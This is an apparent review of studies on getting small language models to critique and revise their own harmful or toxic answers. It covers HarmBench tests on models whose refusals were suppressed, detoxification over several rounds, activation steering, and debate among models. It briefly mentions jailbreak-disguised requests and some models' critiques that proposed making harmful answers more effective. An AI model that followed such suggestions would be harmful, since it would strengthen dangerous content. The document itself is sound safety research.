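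*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* compares two copies of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. One was trained to reason about a whole set of principles, and the other was trained with a replication of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which applies one random principle at a time. A judge preferred the first model's responses in about 77% of comparisons on principles that neither model had seen in training. But the first model also drafted, critiqued and revised each response before giving its final answer, and it had learned to do so from examples written largely by GPT-4.1. Those advantages could account for much of the difference, regardless of how the principles were chosen.

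## Rewording the instructions for four small models

A developer with a small model can also write one broad, explicit pair of critique and revision requests instead of choosing among principles. Chacón Menke and Phan did this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other developers had already suppressed the models' refusals, so the first answers were often harmful.

Each model answered the same 90 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with 15 prompts from each of six categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. The model then critiqued and rewrote each answer once, and a classifier labeled both versions as harmful or harmless. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning, so the results can't show whether training on these revisions would cause the collapse that Zhang saw in a model of similar size.

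The table gives the results from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025.

| Model | Harmful first answers | Harmful revisions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 46.7% | 8.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% | 30% |

Every model improved, but more than half of Qwen2.5's revisions were still harmful. The gap between R1-Llama and Qwen2.5 is far too large to be due to chance with 90 prompts, while Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 differ by only seven revisions.

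R1-Llama is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. That thinking often covered the user's intent and the possible risks when the model refused, but usually left them out when it complied. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that the reasoning made its revisions safer. This is plausible, but the comparison with Llama 3.1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. DeepSeek built R1-Llama from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, while the other model was Meta's own chat version.

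In the revised version, which they presented at a 2025 workshop, Chacón Menke and Phan also give a standard deviation of 31.60% for R1-Llama and 49.02% for Llama 3.1. They read the smaller figure as a sign of more stable harm reduction. But if these are spreads over individual yes-or-no results, they follow directly from the share of harmful answers, $p$, and the number of prompts, $n$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\,p(1-p)}$$

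The first version's rates would give spreads of 28.6% and 39.4%. The published spreads instead match 10 and 35 harmful revisions out of 90, or rates of 11.1% and 38.9%. They would also fit 80 and 55, but those numbers would contradict the strong improvement the paper reports. If this reading is right, the spreads add no information about stability, and Llama 3.1, given the same two requests, produced about twice as many harmful revisions in the second version as in the first.

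### What each clause is for

The critique request lists the same four faults as Anthropic's pair 16: harmful, unethical, dangerous and illegal content. It applies to every response, so an answer about theft cannot get a critique about misogyny. The table compares the main clauses with Anthropic's.

| Clause | Nearest equivalent in Anthropic's pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Critique: identify "if" the answer has any of the four faults | Pair 16 asks for anything with these faults | Makes the model check for each fault, and lets it answer no |
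| Critique: recommend refusing "if necessary" | None | Lets the critique reject the whole answer without making refusal the default |
| Critique: if there is a problem, describe specific changes | Pair 3 asks for improvements in every case | Gives the model something definite to act on |
| Revision: if the question itself is harmful, refuse politely and explain why | None | Tells the model what to write when nothing is worth keeping |
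| Revision: "Output only the revised response" | None | Keeps remarks about the rewriting out of the answer |

Chacón Menke and Phan say they arrived at this wording through repeated testing, because small models needed more explicit guidance than large ones. They report that listing the faults and adding "if necessary" stopped the models from flagging harmless answers. That makes sense, since without "if necessary" the model could take the request as an order to recommend refusal every time. However, they give no counts. R1-Llama's first answer was harmless for 48 of the 90 prompts, so they could have compared how many of those answers it criticized with and without the phrase.

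The permission to refuse is the biggest change from Anthropic's revision requests. Whether the model may refuse depends on the question rather than the critique, so the model has a second chance to notice harm that its critique missed.

The drawback is that a harmful question can have a good answer. A reply that steers a would-be shoplifter to a food bank needs no revision, yet under this clause the model is supposed to replace it with a refusal. Chacón Menke and Phan hoped that polite explanations would keep refusals constructive, but only R1-Llama wrote them consistently. A developer could try asking the model to decline the harmful part and then offer a lawful alternative if there is one.

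How the critique request presents the answer may matter as much as the clauses it contains. The request calls the text "the following answer to a question" without saying who wrote it, and a separate system prompt gives the model the role of an ethical evaluator. This may prevent the confusion about point of view that Anthropic ran into. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It found that models often fail to correct their own errors even though they have the knowledge to do so, and linked this failure to how a model represents roles in a conversation. The errors were in mathematics and logic, so the result may not apply to harmful answers.

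Gemma 2 ran without the evaluator role because it doesn't support system prompts. When Chacón Menke and Phan put the system prompt's text in the user's message instead, both the model's first answers and its revisions became more harmful. Gemma 2's weaker critiques may therefore be partly due to the missing evaluator role.

The experiment didn't include a run with Anthropic's original wording, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new clauses. It also didn't include direct revisions, made without a critique first, so it couldn't test Anthropic's finding that critiques help small models more than large ones.

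### Three failures and what to change

Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 failed mainly because their critiques missed the harm. Cybercrime prompts were especially difficult because the models often justified their answers as educational. The critique request could state that an educational purpose doesn't excuse instructions that someone could use to do damage.

More detailed rules might also help. *Statutory AI* gave the model all the relevant articles of law before a single critique and revision. According to both judges, this beat Anthropic's method by 7.7 to 13 percentage points on every model tested, including Mistral 7B. The experiment changed both the content of the rules and their relevance to the prompt, so the benefit may not come from detail alone.

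The most worrying critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Chacón Menke and Phan don't name the models responsible, but they raise the problem while discussing Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and in their first version they mention that Qwen2.5 sometimes added harm when revising. The clause about specific changes probably contributes. It calls for changes that would make the answer "harmless and ethical", but a model that doesn't recognize a phishing email as harmful may suggest a more convincing subject line. It would be safer to have the model quote the passages to delete, and to forbid suggestions that would make the answer clearer, more complete or more effective.

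Llama 3.1 usually identified the harm, then added a warning and kept the dangerous content. R1-Llama did this too, and at other times missed the harm. More explicit permission to refuse is unlikely to fix this, because the revision request already included an instruction to refuse. The instruction to consider the critique may have competed with the instruction to refuse, since "add a safety warning" is also a specific change. The critique and revision requests could both state that a warning doesn't make harmful content acceptable and that the content must be removed.

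Prompts for safety judges contain wording that developers could borrow. The judge prompt in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) lists "Refusal but then instructions" among its criteria for an unsafe response. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses a worked example in which the assistant calls stealing illegal and then gives advice on robbing someone with a knife. The example labels this response harmful and explains why. A similar example in the critique prompt would show a small model what Llama 3.1 got wrong.

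These changes could make the requests long, and a small model may not follow all of them. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) avoids this in its prompt for rewriting unsafe reasoning by keeping separate instructions for different failures, including "Risk_Blind_Spot" and "Adding_Warnings". This works only if the failure is diagnosed correctly first.

### Asking a closed question first

Qwen2.5 missed harms in its critiques even though it scored 82.1% on the illegal-activities questions in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, after the change that suppressed its refusals. Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that the models keep their safety knowledge but have trouble applying it in an open critique. It may therefore help to ask a closed question, one with a fixed set of answers, before asking for the critique.

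Their own results are evidence against the most obvious version, a yes-or-no question. On a test of commonsense morality, the modified Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. Its score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. If a script asked this model whether its answer was harmful, the model might well say no every time.

Multiple-choice scores are also a poor guide to which model will write good critiques. R1-Llama, the best reviser, had the lowest score of the four modified models in six of SafetyBench's seven categories. Choosing the safe option from a list is a different task from finding the dangerous sentence in a long answer, so a model can be good at only one of them.

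Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, suggest why a model might have some of these abilities without others. They found that largely separate sets of a model's weights support producing harmful content, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. Removing some of these weights made models refuse even when asked only to detect or explain harm, but the models mostly retained both abilities once the researchers got past the refusal. A change to a model could hinder its critiques while leaving its ability to detect harm largely intact. The study used different modifications and didn't look at models critiquing their own answers, so this is a guess about Qwen2.5.

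The gap also exists in unmodified models. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks and had models both classify the requests and answer them. Qwen2.5 72B classified every request as harmful but resisted only 21%. In a test with four kinds of jailbreak, the 7B version gave harmful answers 81% of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases it had classified the request as harmful.

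Ding and colleagues then trained the 7B model with its own closed judgements as the reward. Its attack success rate on that test fell from 81% to 0%, so the judgements evidently contained useful information. But fine-tuning the original model on examples of judging requests lowered its attack success rate on another test only from 51% to 46%, so better judgement did little until the training tied it to the model's answers. A closed question before a critique could have the same problem if the answer doesn't change what the script does next.

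Closed questions don't always produce safer answers than open ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. On BBQ, a test of social bias, 94.3% of the multiple-choice answers were safe, compared with 99.2% of the open ones. On a test of sycophancy, a Claude Opus model's score rose from 42.1% in the multiple-choice format to 75.0% in the open one, possibly because the flattering option was no longer listed.

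The form of the question can also change a model's verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models 20 moral dilemmas, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward the word "no" however the question was phrased. GPT-5.6-Luna instead favored the affirmative verdict, even when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no".

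A developer can check for this by asking both "Is this answer harmful?" and "Is this answer safe?" If a model says no to both, the problem is the wording. If it calls a phishing email safe and not harmful, it has probably misjudged the email, and a different question format may not help. Huang found free text more dependable. When models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, two families of classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time.

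None of these studies puts a closed question before a critique of the model's own answer, so the idea still needs a direct test. The most promising version for these four models would be a multiple-choice question with three options: the answer gives no harmful help, gives harmful help with a warning, or gives harmful help without one. The option with a warning targets Llama 3.1's failure, and shuffling the options would reduce the effect of their order. The script should use the result only to add revisions, because if it could also cancel them, a mistaken "no harmful help" would send a dangerous answer straight into the training data.

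Using a different model as the critic might help more than rewording the critique question. Each modified model had to critique its own answers, but only the first draft requires a model that doesn't refuse. The original Qwen2.5, which scored 20 points higher than its modified version on commonsense morality, could have written the critiques. Small size needn't rule out a model as critic, since *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2025) found that models with 3.8 billion parameters corrected social stereotypes very well if they had proper safety training. It also found that small models were weaker at understanding social norms and explaining themselves, so even a safety-trained critic might judge an answer correctly but explain its judgment poorly.

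## Strong and weak wording over repeated detoxification

Chacón Menke and Phan changed several clauses at once and ran only one round, so their results can't show how much a single sentence contributes or whether extra rounds could replace it. Lee and colleagues varied both the wording and the number of rounds. They had six open models, with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters, complete 500 toxic sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Each model then revised each completion four times, following the same instruction every time and without writing a critique.

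The weak instruction is "Revise the previous completion to be clear, respectful, and non-toxic." The strong instruction adds the sentence "You must not include any hate speech, personal attacks, or profanity." The table gives the average toxicity with the strong instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Share of total fall in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
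| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.311 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.218 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 88% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 91% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 83% |

With the weak instruction, round 1 accounted for 74% to 90% of the fall. Both results fit Bai and colleagues' observation that the first revision removed most of the harm.

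An older experiment with a larger model found much the same. Krishna (2023), in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 revise its completions seven times. The first revision lowered average toxicity from 0.31 to 0.18 at a low sampling temperature and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a higher one, and most of the total drop came in the early revisions.

The shares in the table slightly understate the effect of the later rounds. Rounds 2 to 4 removed 36% of the toxicity remaining after round 1 for Mistral, but only 11% for Qwen2.5 3B. Even for Mistral, toxicity fell by just 0.026, and this took three more generations per sentence. The averages also don't show whether many sentences became slightly milder or a few became much milder. If a few sentences account for most of the drop, a developer could get most of the benefit by revising only those again.

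### What the extra sentence changed

| Model | Strong, round 1 | Weak, round 1 | Strong, round 4 | Weak, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.364 | 0.386 | 0.311 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.218 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.085 |

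The extra sentence of a dozen words made a large difference for Qwen2.5 3B. One revision with the strong instruction left less toxicity than four revisions with the weak one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the sentence made almost no difference.

The gaps for the other models could be mostly chance. The round 0 averages for the two sets of runs differ by up to 0.016, even though the models generated those completions before receiving either instruction. After round 1, the gap between strong and weak wording was about 0.02 for LFM2 and Zephyr beta and less than 0.01 for Mistral and Zephyr alpha. All six gaps favor the strong instruction, so it probably helps a little in general. Model size alone doesn't explain why it helped Qwen2.5 3B so much more, because LFM2 is even smaller.

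Lee and colleagues also reversed the task and told the models to make harmless completions toxic. The prompt's second sentence, which required hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, had a large effect in this task. After one revision, Qwen2.5 7B's toxicity rose from 0.017 to 0.778 with the sentence, but only to 0.116 without it. The models' training had probably discouraged abusive language, so a general request for it had little effect. A few general words were probably enough to make completions respectful because the models already tended to write that way.

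Lee and colleagues' own results show that a weakened negative instruction can still have a large effect, although they write that weakening it eliminates the effect. In another reversed task, the models rewrote a character's action to violate a social norm. Mistral's average moral score, the estimated probability that an action observes the norm, fell from 0.909 to 0.010 with the strong instruction and from 0.923 to 0.054 with the weak one. The models may have been more willing to describe a rude act in a story than to write abuse.

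### Perplexity and fluency

A revision can become less toxic by becoming worse text, so Lee and colleagues also measured perplexity and fluency. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. With the strong instruction, perplexity rose over the four rounds for four of the models, for example from 16.3 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 18.4 to 27.4 for Qwen2.5 7B. It fell for both versions of Zephyr, from 22.1 to 18.1 for alpha and from 25.4 to 23.1 for beta.

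Neither a rise nor a fall in perplexity is clearly good or bad, because a careful paraphrase of an insult may use less predictable words than the insult, and a string of stock phrases has low perplexity. Llama 3.1 8B also graded the completions for fluency. Its scores stayed between 8.7 and 9.0 for every model, which is some reassurance that the revisions still read well.

However, the fluency grades may partly reflect content. When Zephyr alpha made its completions toxic, they became more predictable to GPT-2, but Llama's average grade dropped from 8.98 to 5.83. Llama may have graded them lower because they were offensive. If so, it could also have graded the detoxified sentences higher because they were polite, which would hide a real loss of fluency. Neither measure tests whether a revision keeps the meaning of the original.

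### A shift in the model's activations

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how such a simple instruction works inside a model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these over the original response, $a_0$, and over the first revision, $a_1$. The difference between the two averages is the shift that the instruction produced:

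$$\ell = \bar{x}(a_1) - \bar{x}(a_0)$$

They then computed a second difference from 4,000 non-toxic and 4,000 toxic text fragments:

$$\mu = \bar{x}(\text{non-toxic}) - \bar{x}(\text{toxic})$$

The vector $\mu$ points from toxic text towards non-toxic text. The detoxifying instruction shifted the activations in roughly the same direction as $\mu$, and the toxifying instruction shifted them the opposite way. An instruction to make the text more concise matched $\mu$ less closely, and random directions showed almost no match. The match also held when the researchers computed $\mu$ from a separate collection of toxic and non-toxic comments.

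On its own, this match is weak evidence about the mechanism. The revisions really were less toxic, so their activations should look more like those of non-toxic text whatever caused the change. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They took the average shift from 200 other prompts and added it to the model's activations while it read an ordinary request to finish a sentence, with no instruction to revise:

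$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\bar{r}\,\frac{\ell}{\lVert \ell \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the typical size of the activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The push reduced toxicity more than the strong instruction did for all six models.

The test shows that shifting the activations in this direction is enough to make the text milder, but not that the instruction depends on the same shift. Showing that would require blocking the shift during a revision and checking whether the revision failed. The comparison also gives the added shift an advantage over the strong instruction, because Lee and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and reported the best result for each model, but used only one wording of the instruction.

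If the explanation is right, it would account for much of the pattern in the tables. A general request for respectful text would already lead most models to make the text less toxic, so a list of banned content would add little. The first revision would remove most of the toxicity, leaving less for later ones to remove. But the explanation doesn't predict that Qwen2.5 3B would need the list.

### Ten rounds and falling uncertainty

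Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Michigan State University, ran more rounds and emphasized the later ones. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, they had an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B complete sentences from the same collection and revise its completions, for ten rounds in all. On average, toxicity stopped changing noticeably within about six rounds. The group had already reported the same experiments and six-round figure in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

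The group attributes the levelling off to falling uncertainty. The researchers measured how much the model's possible answers varied in meaning in each round and found that this variation shrank over successive rounds. They propose that each instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes the model more certain of its answer until the answer eventually settles.

To test the link between the first two steps, the researchers compared pairs of rounds from the same conversation. A simple classifier used the change in the model's activations to predict whether uncertainty had gone up or down, and was right 83% of the time. But uncertainty tends to fall with every round, so the classifier may only have learned to tell early rounds from late ones, which would produce high accuracy even if the activated concept had no effect on uncertainty.

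Uncertainty may also fall because all the model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, and several similar answers in a row make another similar one likely. The same could be true of Lee and colleagues' experiment, which also kept the earlier answers in the conversation. Anthropic's loop carries only the latest answer forward and usually changes the principle, so its answers should be less likely to converge.

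In another test, the researchers inserted instructions to be more toxic in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The activations moved sharply towards toxicity each time, so earlier instructions to be less toxic gave little protection against a bad one. A developer who draws a new principle each round should check every principle, because a single badly worded one could reverse the effect of the others.

### One round or six

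The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because one group asked when most of the benefit arrives and the other asked when it stops. Even if 90% of the total drop in toxicity comes in the first round, toxicity can take several more rounds to level off completely. For most of Lee and colleagues' models, it was still falling slightly at round 4.

They also count rounds differently. Liu and colleagues' first prompt already asked for a completion "with non-toxic content", and they counted the response as round 1, so their six rounds include at most five revisions. Lee and colleagues asked for the original completion without mentioning toxicity, so their first revision was an easy task, since it removed harm that the model had not been told to avoid.

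The revision request may also be a cause. Lee and colleagues' instruction sets a fixed standard, which a respectful sentence already meets. Liu and colleagues instead told the model to evaluate its last completion and write one "less toxic than the last sentence". A model could follow that instruction indefinitely, because each new answer is compared with the one before it.

Krishna's experiment casts doubt on how much these differences matter. It used nearly the same prompts as Liu and colleagues, including the early request for non-toxic content, but most of the fall in toxicity came in the first few revisions. The choice of model may matter more, or the six-round figure may mainly reflect small late changes.

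Liu and colleagues also report that jailbreak defense reached its best result in the first round and stayed there. In that test, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether its previous response described harmful behavior, and in later rounds it could keep or change that verdict. It didn't rewrite anything, so the result shows that its verdicts were stable but not whether one revision is enough to repair a harmful answer.

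### Toxic phrases that stay in place

An answer can also stop changing while the harmful text is still in it. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a completion about the American goalkeeper Hope Solo, whom US Soccer suspended for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". Mistral 7B kept the insult in every version. In the second round, it added that many people had found the remark toxic and that Solo had apologized. In the next two rounds, it added comments about the effect on her team and the sport, and the text then stayed the same from the fifth round to the tenth.

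The researchers read the model's revisions for 300 randomly chosen openings and found a similar progression in 87% of them. The model tended to add mild text to its previous answer and often repeated the toxic phrase. From this and their measurements of the model's activations, they proposed that self-correction is superficial, in that the model takes a shortcut to more acceptable output without identifying what was wrong.

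The 87% describes the general pattern of adding text, not the share of answers that kept a toxic phrase. Some openings in the collection contain nothing toxic, such as one about a double killing and protests over police tactics. The Solo example is also debatable because the sentence reports an insult as news, and removing the insult would remove the reason she was suspended.

The task may also have encouraged the repetition, because the model had to complete an opening and then provide the final sentence. Krishna's version explicitly required it to copy the opening. In one of Krishna's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly identified a swear word in the opening as the problem, but repeated it in the revision because the prompt required it. The toxicity score was still above 0.7 after seven revisions.

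The evidence from the activations can also be read another way. In Mistral's later layers, revision lowered a measure of toxicity only from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. Liu and colleagues took this small change as a sign that the immorality remained. But a small change in activations may be enough to alter the output, and Lee and colleagues' causal test suggests that shifts in the right direction have large effects.

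A later paper from the same group, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), tests the question behaviorally. The researchers showed Mistral 7B two of its own answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The model chose correctly less often than it had succeeded in reducing toxicity, and two other small models gave similar results. The researchers concluded that models can correct a response without recognizing which version is better.

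The researchers measured success by comparing the first answer with the last, but they tested the model on two answers drawn at random. Those two could come from neighboring rounds and be almost identical, so even a good judge would do worse on the test than the success rate suggests.

In the same paper, Mistral's answers had an average toxicity of 0.053 without self-correction. Five rounds of revision with a general instruction lowered it to 0.043, and having the model reason in writing first made no further difference. When DeepSeek's chat model supplied feedback on each answer instead, toxicity fell to 0.022. Toxicity was low to begin with, so the absolute gain is small, but the result supports using a separate model as the critic.

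Lee and colleagues didn't count how many toxic phrases remained, so it is uncertain whether models still leave them in place. Mistral's average toxicity fell by more than 80% over four rounds, which would be surprising if most of the offensive phrases had survived, although a classifier may give a lower score to an insult surrounded by mild text. Qwen2.5 3B and LFM2 still averaged 0.218 and 0.311, so they had plenty left to remove. In the example about punching a child, the revision kept the assault and changed what followed.

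An earlier version of the paper includes examples in which the model reworded its answer rather than only adding to it. In one, a son runs outside "with a baseball bat in hand". Over four rounds, his reason for carrying the bat softens from confronting an intruder to defending his mother, then protecting her, and finally keeping her safe. The instruction in that version of the paper asked the model to rephrase the idea and preserve its meaning, which may explain the difference from 2024.

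Newer work tries to make the model find the fault before changing the text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a model detects toxic signals in its own output, rewrites it repeatedly, and is then fine-tuned on the resulting pairs. The paper reports better detoxification than earlier methods on two benchmarks, with the meaning preserved. This suggests that superficial correction is a weakness of some prompts and models more than a fixed limit.

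A developer can easily check for the problem by comparing each revision with the previous draft. If the revision contains the whole draft plus a new sentence, the model has probably added a disclaimer and removed nothing. Llama 3.1 made the same mistake in Chacón Menke and Phan's experiment when it added warnings to dangerous answers.

### From sentence endings to harmful answers

Completing a toxic sentence resembles the harmlessness loop in that the model rewrites its own text in response to a fixed instruction. The models are also about the size of those that Hugging Face and Zhang used. But the harm in these sentences is mostly in the words, so replacing a slur or softening an insult can fix it. An answer about hacking a neighbour's wifi may be politely worded and still harmful because of the information it contains, and removing that information usually means replacing the whole answer.

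A model's success at cleaning up language doesn't guarantee that it can remove dangerous advice. With the strong instruction, one revision reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average toxicity by 67%. In Chacón Menke and Phan's experiment, critique and revision reduced the number of harmful answers from a modified version of that model by only 30%. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and the modification may have weakened the model's judgement, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

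Lee and colleagues' other task is somewhat closer to harmlessness rewriting. The models read about a situation and a character's intention, wrote what the character did next, and revised it once to follow a social norm. The average moral score was between 0.85 and 0.92 before revision and rose to at least 0.987 with the strong instruction and 0.967 with the weak one. As before, a second sentence forbidding inconsiderate conduct made little difference. But most of the first drafts were already acceptable, and nobody had asked the models for help with anything harmful.

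The strong instruction could still be a useful model for a revision request. Its second sentence names what must not appear in the text, and this is easier to check than whether the text meets a general standard such as "non-toxic". For harmful answers, an equivalent sentence might forbid steps, quantities, tool names and working code that would help someone carry out the request. Lee and colleagues' results suggest trying this first on the smallest models, and comparing one round of the longer instruction with several rounds of the shorter one.

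## When another round adds nothing or does harm

Every extra round uses more compute and may leave the answer no better, or make it less useful or less safe. Anthropic's helpfulness scores fell over successive rounds, and most of the drop in toxicity in the sentence-completion experiments came in the first revision. But developers can't use averages like these to decide when to stop revising a particular answer. Experiments that check each revision, or compare it with another use of the same compute, are more useful.

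### Up to four revisions of a counselling reply

In Kim and colleagues' counselling system, a judge model reads the last four turns of the conversation. It rates qualities such as empathy and partnership from 1 to 5, and counts behaviors such as questions and unwanted persuasion. The threshold for each measure is halfway between the averages for good and poor sessions with human counsellors. If a reply misses even one threshold, the judge sends it back with feedback on that measure.

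The main experiments allowed one revision per reply. In a further test, the researchers allowed up to four and scored whole conversations. They set the pass mark two standard deviations below the average for good sessions, and only conversations that still failed were revised again.

| Revisions allowed | Conversations that pass | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
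| 0 | 69.01% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.25% | 8.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 83.92% | 6.7 | 29% |
| 3 | 86.66% | 2.7 | 17% |
| 4 | 87.84% | 1.2 | 9% |

The first revision supplied only 44% of the total gain, although Kim and colleagues write that it supplied most of it. The second revision fixed about the same share of the remaining failures as the first. Later revisions fixed a smaller share, probably because the conversations still failing were the hardest to fix.

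The average scores show a different pattern. Several of them, including partnership and the number of attempts to collaborate, improved significantly after the first revision, but none changed significantly after that. Both results can be true, because more than three quarters of the conversations had passed by then and needed no second revision, so any gain in the others would barely move the overall average. The later comparisons are also weak evidence that nothing improved. Judging by the ratio of the test statistics to the effect sizes, the comparison of rounds 3 and 4 used only about a sixth as many conversations as the first comparison.

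A better reason to stop early is visible in the text. The first revision usually corrected a clear fault, such as too many questions or a bossy tone, while later ones tended to add generic phrases. The same judge wrote the feedback and decided which conversations passed, so some conversations may have passed in later rounds because they used wording the judge favors.

Even the first revision made some replies worse. Sixty mental health professionals rated the revised replies higher on average, with safety rising from 4.03 to 4.43 out of 5. But when a clinician on the research team compared 48 replies before and after revision, 30 had improved, 8 were much the same and 10 were worse in some way. Some revisions had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the person less chance to work out their own reasons for changing. The judge's feedback often caused this directly,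 since one of its standard messages is an instruction to replace a question.

### What a second look adds

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked whether a model that revises its answer does any better than one that simply answers again. In one task, models chose which of four rationales best explained an answer to a maths question. The researchers ran each pass ten times and measured the gain from pass $k$ as

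$$\Delta I^{(k)} = \log_2 \frac{\hat{p}^{(k)}(y^*)}{\hat{p}^{(k-1)}(y^*)}$$

where $\hat{p}^{(k)}(y^*)$ is the share of runs that give the correct answer $y^*$. If that share rises from five runs in ten to six, the gain is 0.26 bits. If it falls to four, the result is −0.32 bits. Tao and colleagues call this information gain, but acknowledge that it is only another way of expressing a change in accuracy.

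On the maths task, all five models gained almost nothing from one revision. Four did about as well as when they answered again without seeing their first attempt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. The researchers then let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise up to five times. Self-revision levelled off immediately. Seeing the other model's answer helped only when the other model was stronger, and only in the first revision.

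Tao and colleagues write that revision never significantly beat a fresh answer. In their own results, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without it on questions about the order of events. The gain is small, but it means a model can sometimes benefit from rereading its work.

Revision did more damage when the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review. All five models moved further from the true rating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error rose by 29%. The prompt asked them to agree or disagree with an earlier rating, which may have encouraged needless changes. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less damage, but still some.

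In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer to the maths task was right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.5% with this hint and 79.1% with ordinary self-revision. Two weaker models fixed only about 17% of their wrong answers, fewer than they would have by guessing among the remaining choices. They benefited mainly because the hint stopped them from changing correct answers.

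These tasks differ from harmlessness rewriting because a model solving a maths problem already has the goal of being correct, so asking it to look again adds no new information. In harmlessness rewriting, the first critique request gives a helpful-only model a new goal, avoiding harm, which would explain why the first round works so well. A second round under the same principle adds much less. Anthropic's random draw usually supplies a different principle, which is new information but may have little to do with the answer.

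Later rounds are therefore most likely to help when they add something specific that earlier rounds lacked. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that vague feedback often stops helping or lowers quality after a few turns, while targeted feedback keeps changing the feature it addresses.

### Fresh samples and outside critics

Tao and colleagues recommend using compute for independent samples or outside checks instead of more self-revision. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate on reasoning problems as it kept refining its answers, but more accurate when it solved each problem several times and took the most common answer. Errors in an earlier draft can mislead a model that reads it, and starting over without the draft avoids this.

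Five replies to a would-be shoplifter will be worded differently, so a developer can't take a majority vote and needs another way to choose between them. If the model is inclined to comply, most of the new answers may also be harmful. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated sampling with three small models on HarmBench. On average, 42.8% of answers were unsafe when each model answered three times and 42.7% when it answered five times. At least one of the five answers was safe for about 70% of prompts, but only a perfect selector would find it every time.

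The main experiment compared ways of revising answers. In self-revision, a model reviewed its own answer without any rules. In self-critique, it followed Anthropic's method and used randomly drawn principles. In the most successful form of debate, three models read one another's answers while a fourth, GPT-4o-mini, questioned them. Some debaters also had a written memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers. The experiment used two groups of three models, each with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from HarmBench, which contains direct requests for harmful things, and CoSafe, where the harm depends on the context of a conversation. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

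| Method | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-revision | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique with principles | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Debate with written memory | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

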